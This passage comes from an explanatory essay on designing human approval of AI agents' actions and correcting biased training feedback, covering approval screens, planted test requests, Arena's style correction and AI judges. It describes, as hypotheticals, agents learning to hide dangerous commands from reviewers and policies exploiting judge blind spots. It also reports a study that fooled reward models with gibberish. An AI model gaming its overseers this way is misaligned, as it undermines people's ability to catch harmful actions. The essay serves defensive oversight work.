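- Only the risky button needs a delay. "Deny" can work immediately.
- If the window loses focus, the delay starts again when the person returns to it.
- The button doesn't have to look inactive. Most people will still be reading the prompt or moving the mouse, and won't notice.

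One developer in the discussion worried that half a second was too short and preferred a full second. Half a second is at least twice as long as people need to cancel a keypress in the laboratory, but they probably react more slowly when absorbed in something else. The same developer disliked countdowns because they draw attention to themselves, and a commenter in another Mozilla discussion argued that people watch the countdown instead of checking whether the software is signed.

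Such delays are now standard practice. *Add double-click protection to bubbles* describes making Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, ignore clicks and taps for a short period after a prompt appears. Mozilla's *UI selection timeout missing on download prompts* (2014) reports that a researcher found no such delay in Firefox's download dialog, and classes this as a security flaw of moderate impact.

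An invisible one-second delay adds very little time to each decision, since the median decision took 16 seconds even on the plainest screen that Hossain and colleagues tested. But the delay prevents only slips, because someone who approves everything out of habit will press the button again a second later.

### A special gesture, and time to undo

For serious actions, the program can require a movement that people rarely make by accident, such as holding a button down or typing a folder's name. The movement should not be one that people make anyway while walking or lifting the phone, as with China's shake adverts. Some people may also be unable to make a special gesture. Liverpool City Council's *Do not rely on motion sensors*, which follows an international accessibility standard, tells developers to offer an alternative to any shake or tilt and to let people switch motion control off. When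 a reader of Ruderman's post suggested accepting only mouse clicks, another pointed out that some people can't use a mouse.

The case for special gestures is based on how slips happen, not on experiments with agents. The gesture should also be rare, because people who have to type a folder's name 50 times a day will soon do it without thinking.

An undo option works even if the user wasn't paying attention when they approved an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a file system that stores an agent's changes separately and leaves the user's own files untouched. The agent works as if the changes were real. At the end, the user sees a list of files that the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes, a decision the agent can't make itself.

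The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, for example, a code checker deleted source files. After each command, the agent received a list of what had changed. It noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the user could still have rejected the changes. Nobody tested whether real users would have noticed the damage in the final list of changes.

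YoloFS also reduced how often Claude Code prompted the user, from 0.9 to 0.4 times per task across 112 routine tasks. The number fell because changes that the user can reverse don't need approval in advance.

An undo period has to be long enough for people to notice the damage. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the researchers could tell whether users noticed, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share who notice immediately is probably lower, since people can't report damage they haven't seen. Some actions can't be undone, such as an agent reading a password, so YoloFS requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files and refuses access if nobody answers.

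### Fewer prompts, sorted by stakes

Asking people less often should help with both tiredness and habituation. Anthropic's automatic mode sorts actions into three tiers. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because version control can reverse the edits. Everything else goes to the AI checker, and the user gets involved only when the agent needs a go-ahead or can't make progress. Chrome's *Permissions request chip* also sorts requests. Requests for the camera or microphone open a full prompt, as do requests that follow a user's own action on the site. Others appear only as a small label.

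Sorting requests with a filter can reduce the number of dangerous actions that get through, even if the filter makes mistakes. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. At the refusal rates of Anthropic's testers (about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts), a person who reviews everything refuses about 0.6 of the ten on average. If a filter sends the person only 50 requests, including eight of the dangerous ones, the person refuses about 1.4. The person refuses more dangerous requests with the filter than without it if the filter sends them at least four of the ten.

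But 1.4 out of ten is still terrible, so the filter also has to block dangerous actions itself or make them reversible. A screen with fewer requests has room to show more about each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends marking actions green, yellow or red according to how hard they are to undo, and Salerno and colleagues also suggest showing whether an action is recoverable.

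A "don't ask again" button also reduces prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that it silently widens what the agent may do. According to that paper, sorting by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security. None of the commercial systems it surveyed in spring 2026 used the published version of it.

Changing the screen's appearance also slows habituation, as the three-week experiment with phone permissions showed. This conflicts with display control, which is meant to keep the format uniform. A reasonable compromise is to keep the facts and buttons in fixed places and let the developer's program vary the background or border. The agent must not control the variation, or it could learn which version people read least carefully.

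### Planted requests

People miss things more often when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. It should affect overseers too, since nearly all of an agent's requests are harmless.

Many airports respond with threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes the software, which inserts a recorded image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and then gives the screener feedback. A developer can plant dangerous requests among an agent's real ones in the same way, both to measure attention, as Anthropic did, and to improve it.

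Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted items on students searching for a letter T among Ls, where one display in ten had a T. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with a known T to 250 ordinary ones and told students the answer afterwards. In a version with two target letters and an eye tracker, planted items raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

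The benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were Ts, they became no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that planted items drew students' eyes first to shapes that resembled the planted target but didn't make them examine more of the display, which may explain the result. A developer who plants only file deletions may therefore train reviewers to spot only deletions. Reviewers need many kinds of planted request, although developers can plant only the kinds of danger they have thought of.

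The experiment used many planted items, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A screen for approving an agent's requests would need fewer to make a difference. If one real request in 100 is dangerous, planting one dangerous request for every 20 real ones raises the dangerous share from 1% to almost 6% and gives reviewers 5% more work. The planted requests have to look like the agent's own, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

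Becker and colleagues also review measures that failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before they could answer and asking them to search half the display at a time. Asking people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether the target was there, did eliminate the effect, but it returned when they then had to decide whether that item was the target. Raters who compare two answers may therefore suffer less from this problem than people who approve actions, because they always have an answer to pick.

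### What the question asks

A rater who sees two answers before choosing criteria may choose criteria that favor the more attractive answer. Developers can reduce this risk by asking raters to state their criteria first, or by giving them criteria. In the closest evidence, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied how training and wording change people's choices.

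Their participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move lost one point, each coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned 50. People can sensibly judge a path by its score so far or by the quality of its decisions, and the two can favour different paths. Suppose one vehicle collects three coins in three moves away from the destination, while another makes three moves straight towards it and collects none. The first has the better score so far, 0 against −3. But the second has made better decisions, because the first is now six moves further from the destination and will finish three points behind if there are no more coins.

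Showing people the score for one of these criteria moved their choices towards it, even though nobody told them to use it. Teaching people a criterion had the same effect when they then judged the same kind of task. When they judged a new game, only the simpler criterion, the immediate score, carried over. The researchers suspect that learning the harder criterion and then a new game had tired people out, and participants' reports of their focus support this.

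The easiest change was to reword the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted choices towards the immediate score. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge that way. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage one criterion significantly encouraged another, so developers can't assume that a new question will have the intended effect.

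The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, and the statistical tests treated each choice as a separate observation, so the smaller effects are less certain than they look. Still, a bare thumbs-up button leaves people to choose their own criterion, and the developer can't tell which one they used.

### Matching the loudness

When people compare two recordings, they tend to prefer the slightly louder one, often without noticing that it is louder. Audio researchers therefore match the loudness before a listening test. This removes the cause of the bias, so they don't warn listeners about it or try to correct for it afterwards.

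A rating screen can do the same with some features by showing both answers in the same plain type, without bold text or headings, and both pictures at the same size. In the earlier example of a rater who glances at two long programs, picking the best of 16 outputs gained 0.20 points of quality. If the screen removes the weakness entirely, the same selection gains 0.44 points, because irrelevant features no longer affect which output is picked.

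Most features of an answer are harder to adjust than loudness. Shortening an answer changes its content, so developers have to match length before the answers are written, for example by giving both models the same word limit. Headings can help readers, but a rater who sees only plain text can't reward a model for using them well. Developers can solve this by collecting separate ratings for content and presentation.

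### When protection becomes a habit

Reviewers can also get used to each extra step. For a reviewer who sees 100 requests a day, replacing the plainest screen that Hossain and colleagues tested with the most effective one adds about 28 minutes of work a day. People under that pressure may stop reading, and the figures in the table would no longer apply. Confirmation steps aren't reliable either, since the grey button for the BeanStocks investment kept its effect even after a payment page. Better displays can also create false confidence. In an experiment that Hossain and colleagues cite, people found an agent's errors faster with a new interface but also became more confident when they were wrong.

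Interventions against dark patterns have a discouraging record too, according to the review by Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty. But these interventions usually come from outsiders who don't control the screen. *From Awareness to Action: Exploring End-User Empowerment Interventions for Dark Patterns in UX* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that points out dark patterns and lets users replace them with better designs. Fifteen people used it for two weeks and felt more in control. However, the researchers had to make each replacement by hand for a small sample of dark patterns, and a website can change its design at any time.

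An organisation that oversees its own agents doesn't have this problem. It can remove the pale button instead of warning people about it, and it has a reason to, because it suffers if an agent deletes its files. This makes failure less likely but doesn't remove habit or tiredness. Owning the screen also helps only if the owner wants careful decisions. A company that buys an agent often has to use the seller's approval screen, and the seller may want high acceptance rates. Even within one organisation, a manager with a deadline may prefer quick approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from having its output approved. They also suggest rotating people between tasks before they tire.

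### A request to delete files

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Free up disk space, but keep anything we can't recreate." The agent asks for approval to run one command that deletes two folders. The "build" folder contains files that the computer can regenerate, but the "scans" folder contains 340 photographed receipts with no backup.

| Part of the screen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| When it appears | For every command | Only for the receipts, because "build" is easy to regenerate |
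| Main text | The agent's sentence: "Removing temporary files you no longer need" | The program's sentence: "Delete 340 files from scans. No other copy found." |
| Details | A one-line command, cut off before the word "scans" | The full list of files, with the user's instruction quoted above it |
| Buttons | A bright "Allow" and a pale "Refuse" | "Delete files" and "Keep files", equally prominent and always in the same places |
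| An early click | Counts as approval | "Delete files" ignores it for one second, while "Keep files" works immediately |
| Confirmation | None | The user types "scans" |
| If nobody answers | The agent continues after a minute | The files stay where they are |
| After approval | The files are gone | The user can restore them for 30 days |

On the old screen, even a careful reader could approve the deletion, because the word "scans" never appeared. The new screen shows the conflict between the instruction and the action, and the agent cannot hide it. The typed name and the delay protect against slips. Skipping the prompt for "build" gives people one fewer request to get used to.

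The redesign also has drawbacks. Keeping deleted files for 30 days delays freeing the disk space, which defeats the user's purpose unless the program moves the files to another disk. The program may also overlook a backup on a disconnected drive and wrongly display "No other copy found", and users who see a few false warnings will learn to ignore the message.

A developer could test the new screen by planting this request in sessions with each version. If the new screen raised the refusal rate from 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers, to 30%, about 95 people per version would be enough to detect the difference. The request should come after at least 50 ordinary ones, when reviewers are probably least attentive.

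## Correcting the training signal and adding AI judges

Some errors reach the log even when the screen is well designed. Search engines have long had this problem because they learn from clicks, and people tend to click whatever is at the top of the page.

### Dividing clicks by attention

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, treat a click as the result of two steps:

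chance of a click = chance of looking at the result × chance of wanting it after looking

Suppose people look at the top result in 90% of searches and click it in 18%. They look at a lower result in 30% of searches and click it in 9%. The raw clicks favour the top result two to one. Dividing clicks by looks gives 18/90 = 20% for the top result and 9/30 = 30% for the lower one, which reverses the order. In training, the software applies this correction by counting each click on the top result as 1.1 clicks and each click on the lower one as 3.3.

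The search engine finds out how often people look at each position by running a small experiment that moves randomly chosen results to the top. If the same result gets clicks in 18% of searches at the top and 6% further down, people look at the top position three times as often. The method doesn't need information about unclicked results, which helps because nobody can tell whether a person rejected them or never saw them. According to *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022), most leading methods were still based on this division six years later.

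The correction counts every click as a real preference, so it also magnifies accidental ones. If 0.5% of searches end in an accidental tap on the lower result, its corrected rate rises by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the same share of accidental taps on the top result. Joachims and his co-authors still found the method robust to noise in simulated clicks, and it improved results on a working search engine.

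Approval prompts produce the opposite error from search results. People don't click a search result they overlook, but they usually approve a dangerous command they overlook, so the developer needs to give refusals more weight. The developer can estimate how much more by planting dangerous commands. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of them, so at that rate each refusal should count about 7.4 times. This weighting would be right on average if real dangers were as easy to spot as planted ones.

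But an agent, unlike a search result, can change how carefully people look. If it learns to hide dangerous commands in long requests, and people then catch 5% of them instead of 13.6%, a fixed weight of 7.4 makes the penalty only 37% of what it should be. The developer would have to keep planting requests in the agent's current style and updating the weight.

### Subtracting length and formatting

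Public rankings of chatbots correct for style in a different way. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into scores. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes adding a term for length:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B) + g × d)))

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length and then rescaled. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) therefore count as nearly equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The fit estimates both g and the models' scores from the votes. Similar terms account for formatting.

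The coefficient for length was 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold type (0.019). If one unit of d is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than an equally good one wins 56% of the votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B, and A's answers are always one unit longer. A's apparent lead is 0.41 points, of which 0.25 comes from length. With only the remaining 0.16, A would win 54% of the votes. Correcting for length and formatting moved the small model Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

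These coefficients don't prove that people are wrong to like long answers. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, as LMSYS points out, and the correction then subtracts some real quality. The coefficients also depend on which features the regression includes. When LMSYS dropped length and kept only formatting, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. A randomised trial that presented the same content at different lengths would separate these effects.

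The list of corrections has grown as people have noticed new biases. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added corrections for tone and emojis, after recent models began to sound more emotional. Very cheerful answers had a small advantage (0.029) and mildly negative ones a small disadvantage (−0.043), but length still mattered most (0.238). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for May 2026 reports that Arena added terms for two more biases, both found in votes from ordinary chats that the site had converted into comparisons. People favoured the answer on the left, and a model did better if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier replies.

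Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style correction. In August 2025 it made the uncorrected version the default for search, because style affected search votes differently and Arena wanted to study this first. Style coefficients estimated on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a competing ranking, found that people preferred answers that took longer to load. Users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, or slow models may be better in some way that the regression doesn't capture. Longer answers also did better here. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with ties making up most of the rest.

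Scale AI could correct for loading time only because it had recorded loading times. A regression can't subtract the effect of a small button or a tired rater if the log doesn't include button size or the number of items the rater has already judged. Recording such details takes little effort and lets developers test for biases they think of later.

Developers can use the same kind of correction when they fit a reward model, and it is clearly worth making. Like removing the reward model's own errors, it makes selection favor quality more, but also favor any unmeasured bias slightly more.

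### Limits on optimisation

A developer can also limit how far training pursues the score, which works even against biases nobody has identified. The usual method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

training objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the outputs have changed. If training finds the best policy under this objective, a feature that adds a fixed amount to the reward ends up with

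final odds = starting odds × exp(extra reward / β)

The penalty restrains weak effects much better than strong ones. The long permission requests in the earlier example began at one in 1,000 and raised approval by two percentage points, or 0.02. With β at 0.05, they settle at about 1.5 in 1,000, whereas without the penalty they would eventually replace the other requests. A trick that raised approval by 40 points would go from one in 1,000 to 75% of requests under the same penalty.

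It also limits improvements as much as tricks, so a clearer way of writing requests that earned two extra points would spread just as little. It offers less protection against tricks that the starting model already uses often. If half of that model's web pages have a bright "accept" button, a two-point advantage raises the share to 60%.

The developer can also set a floor on helpfulness and maximise clicks only among policies that stay above it. If clicks and helpfulness were instead added together with fixed weights, enough extra clicks could offset any loss of helpfulness. In practice, training can raise the weight on helpfulness whenever the policy falls below the floor and lower it when the policy is safely above. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, for instance, a rule that helpfulness may fall by at most 5% would have allowed the moderate version and ruled out the aggressive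 one.

The floor protects only what the helpfulness score measures, and optimisation can push that score down to the floor if doing so improves the training objective. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 98% of users get answers that score 0.90 and the other 2% get answers that score zero, the average is about 0.88, which would pass a floor of 0.85. Separate floors for different groups of users and kinds of task would catch more of these cases, if the developer can identify the groups.

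### Approvals kept out of training

To find out whether training has improved an agent or only its approval rate, a developer needs some judgements that had no influence on the training. Setting aside a random tenth of the approvals, or collecting new ratings in the ordinary way, would expose the reward model's errors but not a human weakness that the agent had learned to exploit.

The reserved judgements should therefore come from people who have more time, the full list of consequences and no backlog. Suppose that ordinary approvals rise from 90% to 96% during training while careful reviewers' approval of the same requests falls from 88% to 85%. The widening gap suggests that the agent has become better at winning approval for requests that careful reviewers would reject. Careful review takes a lot of time, but a check needs far fewer judgements than training does.

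Even a good check loses its independence if the developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and the check measures each with a standard error of one percentage point. The best-looking version will appear about 1.9 points better than average through luck alone. If the versions differ in how well they fool the reviewers, the choice will favour those that fool them best. A developer can avoid this by using one set of judgements to choose a version and another to report its result.

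Public rankings have run into the same problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on Arena, and argues that unequal access to Arena's data lets some companies overfit to the ranking. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased variants, and Arena shares conversation data from those tests to help them improve their models. Arena marks the scores of models tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Scale AI has stricter rules on sharing data and gives outsiders neither the votes behind its ranking nor similar data less than 60 days old.

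### Do AI judges escape human weaknesses?

An AI judge can't choose the wrong answer through a slip of the thumb, and it can't get used to the items if it sees each one in a fresh session. It can also apply more judgement than a fixed rule. In October 2026, Arena replaced the rules it had used to detect agents' failed commands with an AI judge. The rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, and had missed some real errors. The judge considers what each command was meant to do and what happened.

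But AI systems that read screens fall for many of the same designs as people. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted 123 dark patterns into 55 real websites as the pages loaded, then gave shopping and booking tasks to 29 people and five AI agents. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. Three agents received the page's code as well as screenshots, and two received only screenshots.

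| Dark pattern | Avoided by people | By agents with page code | By agents with screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–9% | 9–15% |
| Preselected option | 44% | 13–37% | 19–24% |
| Trick wording | 47% | 43–52% | 34–44% |
| Disguised advert | 60% | 45–69% | 84% |
| Pop-up advert | 86% | 93–100% | 66% |
| False hierarchy | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The similarity at the top of the table has a simple explanation. Neither a person nor a machine can take account of a fee they haven't seen, and both tend to leave a ticked box alone when they are busy with something else. (The figures for hidden information may overstate the problem, because anyone who never opened the text about the fee counted as deceived, including people who didn't care.)

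The agents' weakness to adverts depended on what input they received. Some pop-ups had a close button that was hard to see in a screenshot but easy to find in the code. With disguised adverts, the software that prepared the page for the agents sometimes outlined the fake button and left out the small "Advertisement" label above it. Agents that saw only the full screenshot did better. These are perceptual errors of a kind, and a policy trained with such an agent as its judge could learn to exploit them.

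Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people and agents on any single type of dark pattern, but each figure comes from only a few dozen attempts, so the study could have missed moderate differences. The people were young and mostly well educated. The agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and current models may do better. The agents were also carrying out tasks rather than judging another system's work, and a judge that reads the exact command from the developer's log doesn't see buttons or colours that could mislead it.

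Reward models make errors that no person would make. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model to get high scores from a reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark. The attacking model wrote ordinary sentences, a fixed code swapped each token for another, and the reward model scored the resulting nonsense. After training, the nonsense scored 43.8 on average, and GPT-5's answers scored 17.5. All 800 test outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question.

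Random nonsense scored −3.4, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to just any gibberish. The attacker had to search for the right kind, and Zhang and colleagues made the search easier by removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A chatbot in ordinary training would be unlikely to get that far from normal language, and its developers would notice at once if it did. Less bizarre errors may also score well, and they are more worrying because they would be easier to reach and harder to notice.

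### When two judges are better than one

Combining a person with an AI judge helps most when they make different mistakes. A person immediately rejects gibberish that might fool an AI judge. A person might also approve a deletion because their finger was already moving, a mistake an AI judge doesn't make. If both have to approve an action, an agent can't succeed by exploiting only one of these weaknesses.

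For other errors, a second judge adds little because people and AI models share some biases. Arena's voters favour longer answers and, in some settings, the answer on the left. Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues review found that reward models also overrate long answers, and that swapping the order of two answers can change an AI judge's verdict. Flattery sways both people and AI models. Reward models inherit some of these biases from the people whose choices trained them. The experiment with swapped choices showed that AI judges also have something like choice blindness.

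Shared errors can make a combined system look much safer than it is. Suppose that a person and an AI judge each catch half of an agent's dangerous requests. If their errors were independent, only 25% would get past both. But suppose that half of the dangerous requests are plainly visible, and each judge catches 90% of those. The other half hide the crucial fact, and each judge catches 10%. Each still catches 50% overall, but the share that gets past both is

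½ × (0.1 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 × 0.9) = 41%

An agent trained to get past both judges would also learn to send more commands that both wrongly approve. The remedy is to give the judges different information. For example, the AI judge could read the full command and the record of earlier steps, while the person sees a summary of the consequences.

Requiring two approvals also blocks more harmless actions. If each judge independently refuses 5% of them by mistake, the pair refuses almost 10%. If the developer averages the two scores in training, a very high score from one judge can outweigh a low score from the other, so gibberish could still earn a high reward. If the developer instead puts the scores on the same scale and uses the lower one, the policy has to satisfy both judges.

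A person's verdict is also less useful as a second opinion if they have already seen the AI judge's, because people under time pressure tend to follow an AI system's advice. The program should record the person's answer before revealing any disagreement. Cases where the two disagree are good candidates for careful review, but the developer should also review a random sample of cases where they agree, because any errors they share will be among them.
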